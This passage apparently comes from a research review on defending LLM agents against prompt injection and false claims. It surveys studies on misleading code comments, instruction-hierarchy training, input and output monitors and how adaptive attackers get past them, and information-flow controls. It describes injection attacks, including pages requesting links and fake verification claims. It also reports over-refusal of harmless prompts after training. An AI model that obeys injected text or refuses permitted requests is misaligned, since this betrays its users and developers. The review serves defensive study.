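| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

With false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten vulnerable functions that it had caught with true notes, and caught only one that it had missed with true notes. The drop for deepseek-v4-pro is less certain because it is based on 29 functions. In four of the seven configurations tested later, false assurances cut detection significantly, by 13 to 19 points.

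False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any configuration, and sometimes raised it. The model would look for the supposedly missing check, find it and judge the function safe.

Each false assurance replaced a true warning about the real problem, and losing that warning may account for part of the harm. But false alarms also replaced true notes about checks that existed, so the loss of a true note doesn't by itself explain why the two had different effects.

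### Measuring the asymmetry

Accuracy can hide how far a model defers to a note. A model that flags almost everything will seem immune to false assurances, and a false alarm can't push it much further. Liu and Gao therefore measure how far each kind of false note moves verdicts towards its own claim:

A = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)].

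The first bracket covers vulnerable functions and the second covers fixed ones. *A* is zero if false assurances and false warnings shift the model's verdicts equally, and positive if false assurances shift them more.

Liu and Gao devised the measure after seeing results from four configurations, so they wrote down a prediction before testing seven new ones. In those seven, false assurances made "safe" verdicts 11 points more common on average, while false alarms made "vulnerable" verdicts 6 points less common. The average asymmetry was +0.16 (95% interval +0.10 to +0.24) and was positive for six of the seven. The exception, kimi-k2.6, flagged most functions regardless of the notes.

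This qualifies the account that notes only make models more or less willing to flag code. If that were their only effect, false alarms should have raised the number of "vulnerable" verdicts. The two studies are compatible because Shahriar and colleagues gave a general verdict, whereas Liu and Gao's notes pointed to a particular operation that the model could inspect.

### Why assurances escape checking

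The models' answers suggest that they often didn't check. By a conservative count based on wording, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances, which it tended to repeat as fact. Alibaba's qwen-plus disputed more false assurances (45%) than false alarms (36%), and false assurances didn't mislead it on these functions.

Assurances might be harder to disprove than alarms, because a model has to establish that a check is missing rather than find one that exists. Liu and Gao tested this by asking deepseek-chat to verify each claim in a separate request. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually disprove an assurance when asked.

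Difficulty still seems to have some effect. Of 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, deepseek-chat refuted every false assurance in 36 pairs and every false alarm in 48. It also rejected warnings too readily in general, dismissing 45% of the true ones but only 2% of the true assurances.

### A prompt that failed and a check that worked

Liu and Gao first tried four ways of changing how the audit prompt presented the notes. The best one relabelled each assurance as a claim to verify. On the 83 functions with false assurances, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 64% to 82% (*p* = 0.001 after correcting for testing several methods).

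The gain largely disappeared when Liu and Gao repeated the test on new functions. Detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could easily be due to chance. They had chosen the method because it did best on the first set, so its score there was probably partly luck. Many of the prompt fixes that developers use may have the same weakness, since it is easy to try several wordings and keep the one that scores best.

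Two other methods failed. Removing all assurances didn't help when they were false, and it lowered detection by 10 points when they were true. Printing the source line that each assurance cited had no effect, even when the line plainly contradicted the assurance.

Liu and Gao then moved the checking out of the audit:

1. A separate request gives the model the function and the analyser's claims, and asks it to quote the code that decides each one.
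2. The model marks each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear.
3. The audit prompt includes the confirmed claims, labels the unclear ones, and lists the refuted ones as contradicted by the code.

They developed this method on one set of functions, then ran it once, without further changes, on 300 unseen pairs. With false assurances, deepseek-chat's detection rose from 54% to 66% (*p* = 0.002), and its accuracy with true notes didn't change. Qwen-plus's detection rose from 78% to 84%, which was not statistically significant, and there were signs of a small loss of accuracy with true notes.

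In the earlier development tests, deleting the refuted claims helped about half as much as listing them. Explicitly contradicting a claim seems to help more than deleting it, though the extra request adds to the cost of every audit.

The models saw short functions in isolation, so an agent that could run the code or open other files might do better. Most configurations ran without reasoning, and none used a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The harm also varied between samples. False assurances lowered qwen-plus's detection by 11 points on the 300 new pairs, but had barely lowered it before.

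### Do false comments mislead reviewers?

Studies of code comments seem to disagree. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found that comments easily swayed older models, and *ALIBI* (2026) found that fabricated safety claims mislead vulnerability detectors. But *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) found no significant effect on any of eight models. The table compares Moon and colleagues' tests with Thornton's.

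| Study | Models | Task | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and colleagues | Six general models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Decide whether a solution to a programming problem is correct | 2,000 |
| Thornton | Eight general models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 | Find one known flaw in a short sample | 100 |

In the first study, a comment declaring the code correct raised GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Python solutions from 84.7% to 92.2%, but lowered it on incorrect ones from 63.1% to 51.0%. The comment made the model more likely to approve both correct and incorrect code. Comments that described the author as an expert had much less effect.

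Thornton compared bare code with the same code plus comments that falsely claimed a security review had approved it. The detection rate fell from 95.0% to 94.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 93.0% to 91.9% for GPT-5.2. It rose from 53% to 58% for the weakest model, which has 16 billion parameters. None of the differences was statistically significant.

The type of flaw may explain part of the disagreement. Thornton wrote the samples, most of them 15 to 60 lines long, and confirmed that ordinary scanners could detect every flaw. The leading models caught nine in ten without help, so there were few uncertain cases where a comment could change the result. GPT-4o was often wrong about incorrect solutions, which left more room for influence. No study has tested this by giving the same models both easy and hard flaws with the same comments.

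Thornton's differences are also net changes (lost detections minus new ones), so a small difference can hide many reversals. With the false comments, Llama 3.3 missed 12 of the 72 flaws it had caught before, or 17%, but caught 11 that it had missed, for a net loss of 1 point. Thornton ran each case only once, so some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between runs.

An attacker's persistence may also matter. *ALIBI* studies adaptive attacks, whereas Thornton used only fixed comments and names this as a limitation. The finding of "no significant effect" therefore applies to careless or one-off false comments on fairly obvious flaws and doesn't show what a determined attacker could achieve. With 100 samples, Thornton's study could reliably detect an effect of 10 points but could miss one of 5.

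Thornton's scoring has another weakness. A model passed if its answer contained a keyword for the flaw, and none of the code samples were safe, so a model that called everything vulnerable could have scored well.

This also affects the most successful defence in the study, which gave the model a scanner's findings and asked it to verify them. Detection reached 96.9%, and the method recovered 47% of the flaws that models otherwise missed. But the findings pointed to real flaws, and the study didn't penalise models for accepting them without checking. When Liu and Gao included fixed functions as well as vulnerable ones, true notes from an analyser barely improved accuracy.

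The studies also differ over whether to hide comments from the reviewer. According to Liu and Gao, *ALIBI* found that telling detectors to distrust comments protected them less than isolating the code from comments the model couldn't verify. Thornton advises against removing comments because DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% without them. This evidence is weak because the difference was not significant, and the comments removed were false ones, so 89% was just the model's score on code without comments.

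Instead of choosing whether to include comments, a team can run the review twice, with and without them, and keep every flaw reported in either run. Thornton found that this raised detection to 96.1%, at twice the cost. Combining the reports can only add warnings, so the team would also need to measure how many of the extra ones are false.

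## Training models to rank sources of instruction

A system message can warn a model about instructions in tool outputs, but in *IH-Benchmark* such warnings helped some models a great deal and others hardly at all. Developers therefore also try to train models to rank sources when deciding which instructions to follow, though this training doesn't cover which sources to believe.

### Aligned and misaligned instructions

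*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's first published method for training models to rank sources of instruction, put system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs. It argued that models often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's. So that models would still follow some lower-ranking instructions, the paper divided these instructions into aligned ones, which fit the purpose of the higher-ranking instructions, and misaligned ones, which oppose that purpose or have nothing to do with it. If a developer sets up a car sales assistant, a user's request to speak Spanish is aligned, while an order to sell a car for $1 is misaligned.

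To make aligned examples, the researchers had a language model write compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into parts. They then placed the parts at different levels and trained a model to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message.

For misaligned examples, the model was trained to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction. In one example, the system message asks for the main verbs in a text, and the text is an instruction to become a greeting bot. The right answer lists the verbs in that instruction. If the model couldn't sensibly continue, the right answer was to refuse.

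To get correct answers for these text-processing tasks, the researchers added a system message telling a model to treat any instructions in the text as data. They discarded the cases where the model still followed injected instructions, then trained the model on the remaining answers without the system message. The model thus learned to treat such instructions as data even without the message.

For web browsing, they trained an attacking model to write injections into search results. One successful injection was a polite request to include a link to a particular site.

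Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version that had similar training without them. Training on the examples improved resistance to system message extraction by 63%. It also improved resistance by up to 34% against attacks left out of the training data, such as jailbreaks (prompts that try to break a model's safety rules) and injections through tools other than the browser. It worked much better than stating the ranking in a system message.

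The retrained model was more likely to refuse harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks and harmless questions about its system message. The training method also treated every instruction in a web page or tool output as misaligned. This rule is simple to train, but it would teach a coding agent to ignore the README's ban on hand edits. High scores on data like this can also be misleading, since Wang and colleagues later found models that had learned to recognise suspicious sentences or text near the start of the prompt instead of roles.

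### IH-Challenge

Reinforcement learning seems well suited to teaching a ranking, because developers can create conflicts between instructions and reward the model for following the right one. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes three ways this can go wrong. The model may fail because an instruction is complicated, not because it misjudged the ranking. A language model acting as judge may give the wrong score. The model being trained may also earn high scores by refusing anything that looks suspicious.

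*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) presents a training set designed to avoid these problems. Each task has a higher-ranking instruction that is easy to follow, such as "Output must be valid JSON", and an empty slot for a lower-ranking message. A short Python program checks only whether the answer follows the higher-ranking instruction, so the grading stays valid whatever an attacker writes in the slot.

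They define the ranking in terms of sets of responses. Let *B*₀ be all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions at level *i*, counting down from the system message. Then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

If the system message requires JSON and the user wants the text in French, the model can do both. If the user wants no JSON at all, the model can't follow both instructions, and the system message takes priority.

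This rule settles conflicts but doesn't determine whether a source may give instructions at all. Taken literally, it would require a model to include a link whenever a web page asked for one, as long as no higher-ranked source had ruled out links. Under the Model Spec, the page has no authority by default, so the model doesn't have to follow the request even when nothing conflicts with it.

Training uses a second model, without safety guardrails, as the attacker:

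1. The attacker writes a message for the empty slot and tries it on the current version of the model.
2. It sees whether the attack worked and revises the message, up to a fixed number of attempts.
3. The final message goes into the slot, and the model in training writes several responses.
4. The Python program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

The attacker is not trained, but its messages get harder to resist because it tests them against a model that keeps improving. Guo and colleagues also trained the model on ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, to preserve its other abilities.

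They trained GPT-5 Mini this way. In the table, higher is better in every row.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 16 tests of the ranking | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 83% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes injections | 88% | 91% |
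| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |

Many of the tests differ from the training tasks, and some need a language model as judge, so the model learned more than how to satisfy the Python programs. The injection test uses a fixed set of attacks, so the perfect score on it is limited evidence. The gain on the public test was only 3 points.

The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models on IH-Challenge tasks. The attackers could keep revising their messages, and those who succeeded against a target split a bounty. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model, 11.7% against the trained one, and 7.1% when a second copy of the trained model checked each answer. In a separate test, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the finished model, and its success rate climbed steadily, so the training makes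 attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

### Guarding against refusals

IH-Challenge also contains harmless requests rewritten to look forbidden. In one, the system message gives the model a password and adds that it isn't confidential, so refusing to reveal it counts as a failure.

Guo and colleagues trained another version without these tasks. It was slightly better at resisting lower-ranking instructions, averaging 95.7% compared with 94.1% for the version trained on the full set, so developers who measured only resistance would have chosen it. But it scored 83.1% instead of 95.0% on handling harmless requests, and 61.3% instead of 77.3% on helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations.

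Training on the harmless tasks improved the model most on similar cases, where its score rose from 79% to 100%. On harmless requests from TensorTrust, a separate test, its score fell from 91% to 90%. Its science and mathematics scores hardly changed, but users' preference for its style fell from 46% to 40% on OpenAI's measure, a drawback most users would encounter in ordinary conversation.

### Weighting serious violations

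IH-Challenge grades each response as a pass or a fail, so a model loses as much for ignoring a developer's word limit as for revealing a secret PIN. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, instead push the model harder on some violations than on others. They use five levels, numbered from the top:

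- 0: the platform's rules;
- 1: the developer's system prompt;
- 2: settings for the individual user;
- 3: the user's message;
- 4: data and tool outputs.

Their method modifies direct preference optimization (DPO). In each pair of responses, the preferred one, *y*₊, follows the higher-ranking instruction, and the rejected one, *y*₋, follows the lower-ranking one. The ordinary DPO loss for one pair is

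L = −log σ(β · Δ), with Δ = log[π(*y*₊)/π₀(*y*₊)] − log[π(*y*₋)/π₀(*y*₋)].

π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen earlier copy. Δ therefore measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. The loss falls as Δ grows.

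Gravity-Weighted DPO subtracts an offset δ that depends on the two levels in conflict:

L = −log σ(β · Δ − δ), with δ = α · (*j* − *i*) · (4 − *i*).

Level *i* is the one that should prevail, and level *j* is the source of the conflicting instruction. The offset δ grows with the distance between the levels and with the rank of level *i*. Bolliger and Jäger set α to 0.3 and β to 0.1. When a tool output conflicts with the platform's rules, δ is 0.3 × 4 × 4 = 4.8. When it conflicts with the user's message, δ is 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3. To reach the same loss as in ordinary DPO, Δ has to be larger by δ/β, which is 48 in the first conflict and 3 in the second.

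Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on about 8,700 pairs. Training started with conflicts between distant levels and added closer ones in stages. The model also received special markers and a learned signal for each level. The table includes a simpler offset, α · (*j* − *i*), which depends only on the distance between levels.

| Version | Conflicts resolved correctly | Same conflicts in plain text | Harmless requests refused |
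|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.5% | 66.0% | 4.4% |
| Ordinary DPO | 81.4% | 79.0% | 12.0% |
| Offset for distance | 71.9% | 84.3% | 2.4% |
| Offset for distance and rank | 83.8% | 79.3% | 5.7% |

The rise from 24.5% to 83.8% exaggerates the benefit of training, because the original model had not been trained on the new markers and returned an empty answer to about half of the marked conflicts. On the same conflicts in plain text, the figure rose from 66.0% to 79.3%.

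The full offset halved the refusal rate compared with ordinary DPO. Its 2.4-point lead in resolving conflicts could be chance, since Bolliger and Jäger trained each version only once. The simpler offset led to fewer refusals than the full offset and did better on plain text, which contradicts their claim that the full offset improves on it without a trade-off.

The best version resolved only 71.9% of conflicts between neighbouring levels. The offset also doesn't depend on how much harm an instruction could do. A web page that contradicts a platform rule about formatting gets the largest offset, while a tool output with an instruction to delete files the user wants to keep gets the smallest. The tests cover only written answers, not agents that use tools, and include no attacks designed to defeat this training.

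### Noticing, ranking and acting

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, divide a model's handling of instructions into three steps: noticing the relevant instructions, ranking them, and producing an answer that respects the ranking. A wrong answer alone doesn't show which step failed, so they examined the written reasoning behind wrong answers and assigned each error to the earliest step that failed.

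Instructions are hard to identify because the same text can be an instruction in one task and not in another. In an example from Kariyappa and Suh, an email asks when a company's next model will be released, and the system message forbids sharing project details with outsiders. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the agent only has to report the question. If the user wants the agent to answer new emails, the question becomes a request to reveal the date, which conflicts with the system message. Kariyappa and Suh also count an action as a conflict if it goes beyond what higher-ranking parties authorised, which closes the gap in the set rule above.

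Three models were tested on conflicts between a system message and a later user message, with zero, four or eight harmless exchanges in between. Longer conversations generally led to more errors, especially when the system message set rules about the form of the answer. With no extra exchanges, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly got the ranking wrong. In longer conversations, it increasingly failed to mention the system message's rule.

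Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors on safety tasks mostly came at the last step. In one case, a system message forbade revealing an access code, and the user asked for the system instructions as pseudocode. The model noted in its reasoning that the access code must not appear, but included it in its answer. Similarly, a model may detect a bad statistic or tool result but fail to discount it. The diagnosis of Sonnet's errors relies on another language model's reading of its reasoning, which may not fully reflect how Sonnet reached its answers.

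A simpler experiment shows that a model can stop following a rule it still recognises. The system message told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English, and the last user message asked for French. The model kept to English in 61.7% of cases after one extra exchange and in none after eight. Yet when asked directly whether the request conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, it nearly always answered correctly.

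### Two kinds of monitor

Kariyappa and Suh used this ability to build two repairs that need no training:

- **Input monitor.** While the model starts its answer, a second run of the same model checks whether the latest message conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction. If it does, the harness discards the answer, adds a warning and starts again.
- **Output monitor.** The model drafts an answer, checks the draft for violations and rewrites it if necessary.

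The output monitor can catch failures at any of the three steps, because it checks the answer itself. It cut violations of the system message's rules about the answer by 81% to 99% across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. But it increased the median response time on requests without a conflict by 48%, compared with 17% for the input monitor.

Both monitors were weaker against an attacker that revised its messages. On GPT-5.3, the input monitor cut successful attacks by 45% and the output monitor by 30%. The input monitor had detected almost all of the attacks that still succeeded, but the model complied despite the warning. The output monitor more often approved the bad answer. With Claude, it also tended to accept refusals that quoted the phrase they were supposed to protect.

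Most of this evidence concerns users who contradict system messages, rather than files or tool outputs. In a separate test on AgentDojo, both monitors reduced the success rate of injections against Gemma from 3.69% to zero. There was little room for improvement, because Gemma's rate was already low and the other two models' rates were already close to zero.

### Steering the ranking at inference time

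Developers can also use steering to enforce the ranking. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, do this with a method called V-Steer. A transformer contains many attention heads, each of which combines information from earlier tokens. A head's output is a weighted sum,

*o* = Σₜ *a*ₜ · *v*ₜ,

where *v*ₜ is the value vector the model has stored for token *t*, and *a*ₜ is the attention it gives to that token. V-Steer multiplies some of the stored vectors by a number *m*ₜ, so the output becomes Σₜ *a*ₜ · *m*ₜ · *v*ₜ.

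The software locates the two conflicting instructions and finds the attention heads where the lower-ranking one contributes more to the first word of the answer. In those heads, it multiplies the value vectors of the higher-ranking instruction by 3.5 and those of the lower-ranking one by 0.25. It makes this change once, before the model starts to write, so it hardly slows generation. Steering the attention weights directly made generation 2.4 times slower.

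In simple conflicts between a system message and a user, steering raised the share of answers that followed the system message from 4–18% to 70–92% on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On IHEval, a broader test, steering combined with a prompt that stated the ranking beat a recent training method by 0.4 to 1.7 points on three models but trailed it by 8.8 points on a fourth.

The method can't identify which instruction has authority or where the conflict is. It also favoured an intern's instruction over a chief executive's when Zeng and colleagues set it to do so. It can treat the entire system message as one side of the conflict and the entire user message as the other, but this also weakens the user's question. On Llama-3.1-8B, that version cut accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.1% to 57.6%. A weaker setting lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points and still raised obedience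 to the system message from 6.8% to 60.6%.

Steering can also do harm when the instructions agree. On such prompts, it lowered scores on two sets of safety tasks by 7.5 and 8.6 points. The study provides little evidence about injections in tool outputs, because Llama scored zero on the tasks that tested them, with and without steering, even when the instructions agreed.

### Markers and mock tool calls

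Training and steering both depend on a record of where each passage came from. A developer can easily provide one in the prompt. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes two ways to do this. In delimiting, the developer puts special symbols before and after a document and tells the model not to obey anything between them. In datamarking, the developer inserts a special token throughout the document, so the model can recognize the document's text without keeping track of where it began.

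Markers don't force the model to respect the boundary, and an attacker can forge them, just as with the typed privilege numbers, unless the harness removes the forged copies. Datamarking also changes the text the model reads, which could matter for code, where a stray character can change the meaning.

Another idea is to put untrusted text in a tool message, using a boundary that models have already learned. Tool outputs rank lowest in OpenAI's hierarchy, so a developer might expect a model to be least likely to follow instructions there. Gros and Gleave (2026) tested this in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, with seven models as judges of other models' answers. They put the untrusted answer in the result of a fake tool call, then had an automated attacker search for text that would win a good verdict.

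The mock tool call didn't reliably help any model. When models had to mark mathematics answers right or wrong, it usually made attacks more successful. Many of those attacks included a claim that the answer had already been verified. Such a claim may be more believable in a tool result, since tools are usually right.

This fits the earlier evidence that some models trust a calculator's output more than a user's. Most models in this test answered without extended reasoning. In a small follow-up with one of them, reasoning removed the disadvantage of the mock tool call but didn't stop all the attacks.

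### Separate embeddings for instructions and data

A role tag marks only the edges of a message. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, suggest that this signal fades in long inputs, and attach the role to every token instead. A model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before processing it. They add a second list that depends on the token's role:

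*e* = *e*(token) + *e*(role).

The model learns one list each for system messages, user messages, data and its own output, which adds very few parameters.

On Llama-2-13B, with no attacks in the training data, the embeddings raised average resistance to injections from 50.6% with special markers to 66.4%. Against an attack that adds a fake answer to the original task and then a new instruction, resistance rose from 7.2% to 40.4%. The benefit was smaller when the training data included attacks. Markers alone then stopped 99.2% of attacks like those in training, and the embeddings stopped 99.8%. On attacks unlike those in training, markers alone stopped 82.9% and the embeddings stopped 90.3%.

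Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, give data tokens a different embedding without adding parameters. They split each data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and rotate each pair by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). The word "delete" therefore has one embedding in the user's request and another in a web page. They fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, without any examples of attacks. The table shows the average injection success rate across the models.

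| Test | Markers and a prompt | Rotated embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, standard attacks | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, altered attacks | 45.0% | 36.0% |

Almost all of the average improvement against altered attacks came from Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, while Llama 2 7B became more vulnerable to them.

Zverev and colleagues also gave the injected words the embeddings for instructions and changed nothing else in the input. The model then carried out the injection almost twice as often. The research on role confusion lacked this kind of causal test, although the test applies only to models trained with rotated embeddings.

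The two studies report conflicting results for Wu and colleagues' method, perhaps because of differences in training. Zverev and colleagues found that, on average, it hardly improved on markers, and that the difference it created between instructions and data became less distinct in later layers. Bolliger and Jäger's experiments suggest a different benefit, fewer refusals of harmless requests. When they removed the role embeddings from the version with the simpler offset, these refusals rose from 2.4% to 57.6%, while correct resolutions fell only from 71.9% to 67.7%.

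Separate embeddings require changes to the model and further training, so developers who use a closed model through its provider can't add them. Both studies used small models and single exchanges, and Wu and colleagues concede that their method offers limited protection against attackers who adapt to it. A strict division between instructions and data also works poorly for a README that the user wants the agent to follow, because marking the file as instructions gives any malicious line in it the same status.

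All of these methods depend on the harness to assign each piece of text the right role. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that models learn to give privileged text more influence, so a harness that puts a web page's text in a system message gives that influence to the page's author. This mistake can become more dangerous as training makes models better at favoring privileged text.

### Tracking origin in software

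Some systems enforce the ranking outside the model. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes one of them, CaMeL, which uses two language models. The planner receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a date or an address. Ordinary software runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

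An injection that reaches the quarantined model can't add a step to the plan, but it could still change a value, such as the address to which the plan sends a report. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, CaMeL checks these tags against a written policy and allows or blocks the call.

FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), works similarly. It labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label, so a summary of a trusted file and a stranger's web page is untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that both systems keep untrusted text away from the planning model. *Flowsh* (2026) brings such labels to a command shell for agents. One of its policies lets data leave the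 system only if every recipient may read it. A looser version also allows other transfers, as long as untrusted text could not have influenced them.

Where its policy applies, such a system doesn't depend on the model's judgement. A web page may fool the quarantined model, but it can't change the label on the result. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the method needs no retraining and works with closed models. It also warns that features of Python, such as error handling, make it hard to prove where information can flow.

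The protection depends on the quality of the labels and policies. Someone has to decide which sources to trust, and the FIDES researchers had to add labels to AgentDojo before testing their system on it. Strict policies can also block legitimate work. In the invoice example, the agent doesn't know which file to repair until it has read the test log, which the planner can't see. The planner can write a plan that uses a file name from the log, but it can't easily plan for a problem it didn't foresee. If the user wants the agent to follow the README, someone must also decide how far the file's instructions may change the plan.

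Labels can't show whether a value is true. In the earlier example of the forged bill, the software can record that the new account number came from an email and require the user's approval, but it can't verify that the account belongs to the supplier.

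## Training models to match belief to a source's reliability

Security labels can't show whether a claim is true, so an agent also needs some idea of how reliable the claim's source is. People often judge this from experience, and check a colleague's figures more closely if earlier ones were wrong. A model could likewise learn from a source's record, during a task or in training. Developers can also estimate reliability outside the model and use the estimate to weight each source's claims.

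### Relying on an imperfect partner

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios in which an agent works with partners that sometimes fail. Each scenario requires three decisions in a row. In one scenario, the agent has three jobs and can either delegate each one to a partner or pay for a backup that is certain to succeed. The agent learns how the partner performs only by delegating.

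The prompt states the partner's chances of success and the cost of every action, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at each step. It is the action *a* that minimises

Q(*h*, *a*) = C(*h*, *a*) + Σₒ P(*o* | *h*, *a*) · V(*h*, *a*, *o*),

where *h* is everything the agent has seen so far, C is the expected cost of the current step, *o* is the feedback the action might produce, and V is the lowest expected cost of the remaining steps. Because of the second term, an action that costs more now can still be the best one if its feedback improves later decisions. The last column of the table covers 15 scenarios of this kind.

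| Model | Best choice, average over decisions | Best choice at all three steps | Paid more now to learn more (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 0 |

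Some of the weaker models detected the evidence but responded to it incorrectly. Chu and Huang wrote 36 pairs of cases that differed in the partner's history or behavior. Sonnet correctly changed or kept its choice between the two cases in all 36 pairs, but chose the best action in both cases in only 31. In one pair, the best choice was to keep a basic contract after the partner had succeeded and switch to a performance contract after a failure. Sonnet and Gemini chose the performance contract after the success and a more expensive guaranteed contract after the failure.

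Models also bought tests that weren't worth the price. In 32 scenarios, the best first move was to test neither of two contributors, but Sonnet bought a test in 29 of them and Gemini in 26. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 needless tests would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have improved a later decision.

Yet Sonnet passed up useful information that it could have gained through ordinary work. In a shipping scenario, it reserved the routes proposed by two advisers instead of relying on one adviser. Reserving both routes costs slightly less at first (1.837 compared with 1.860), but reveals only whether at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which lowers the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681. In seven matched pairs of scenarios, Sonnet always bought the useful information when it was sold as an audit, but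 never divided the work in the way that would have revealed it.

Giving the models the exact probabilities didn't solve the problem. On a set of 24 scenarios, Haiku corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones, and Luna corrected four of six but made three new ones. Estimating a source's reliability and acting on the estimate are therefore separate skills. Zhang, Jiang and Lu found the same gap in their stories about two observers.

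Sol's results show that a strong model can get nearly all of these decisions right when the prompt states the rules. Real documents don't come with their authors' error rates, so an agent would first have to build the record that Chu and Huang provided.

### Learning which sources to trust in training

A model might build up such a record during training, if other training text keeps confirming one source's claims and contradicting another's. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with invented sources. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, in two stages:

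1. The model read definitions that linked an alias, such as "xyz", to a famous person, such as Cleopatra. It also read separate questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition started with one of two random strings, or tags, which stood for its source. Definitions with the "reliable" tag always agreed with the answers (xyz was a queen), and definitions with the "unreliable" tag never did.
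2. The model read definitions of new aliases with the same two tags, but no questions or answers about them.

When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model's answers matched the definitions more often if the definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but held up over 20 repetitions with different random tags. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, so the first stage must have changed how much the model learned from later text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning.

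The tag could even matter more than whether a definition was true. In one version, definitions with the reliable tag were true about 95% of the time instead of always. The model absorbed the false definitions with that tag more than the true ones with the unreliable tag, even though the questions and answers in its training contradicted the false ones. A model that learns this way may do well on average, but it will also absorb a trusted source's mistakes.

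The way training updates a model may partly explain the effect. Each example pushes the model's parameters in a direction called its gradient. After the first stage, the gradients of new definitions with the reliable tag were better aligned with those of the related questions, so learning such a definition would also tend to improve the model's answers to those questions. Consistent with this explanation, the effect weakened when each update averaged over more examples, but overall performance also fell.

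Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained probes on the model as it answered questions about an alias, to detect which tag had introduced the alias. The probes failed with the standard word order. This suggests that the model doesn't look up the source when it answers, and that the tag matters mainly when the model learns the claim. If so, it would be hard for a model to stop believing a claim after learning that the source was a fraud.

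When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable one, which doesn't fit a simple account of earned trust. The researchers could not explain this result, and it disappeared when they merged the two stages of training.

The experiments used small artificial datasets and measured what a model learns during training. When the researchers put the definitions in the prompt instead, the model used them but showed no implicit meta-learning. The results therefore don't establish that an agent would give more weight to a page from a reliable website when reading it during a task.

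### Web addresses in pretraining

A model could learn about real sources during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, if each document came with its web address. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested a simplified version of this with invented biographies. One eighth of the text described people the model encountered 100 times each. The rest was filler about so many other people that the model could learn almost nothing about any of them.

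The filler reduced the model's capacity for storing the useful biographies by a factor of 20. When the researchers put the same special token in front of every useful biography, capacity fell only by a factor of two. They compare this token to the address "wikipedia.org" and conclude that models can learn on their own which websites are rich in knowledge. The model learned which text was worth memorising, but this doesn't show that it could learn which text was true, because the filler was too rare to learn rather than false.

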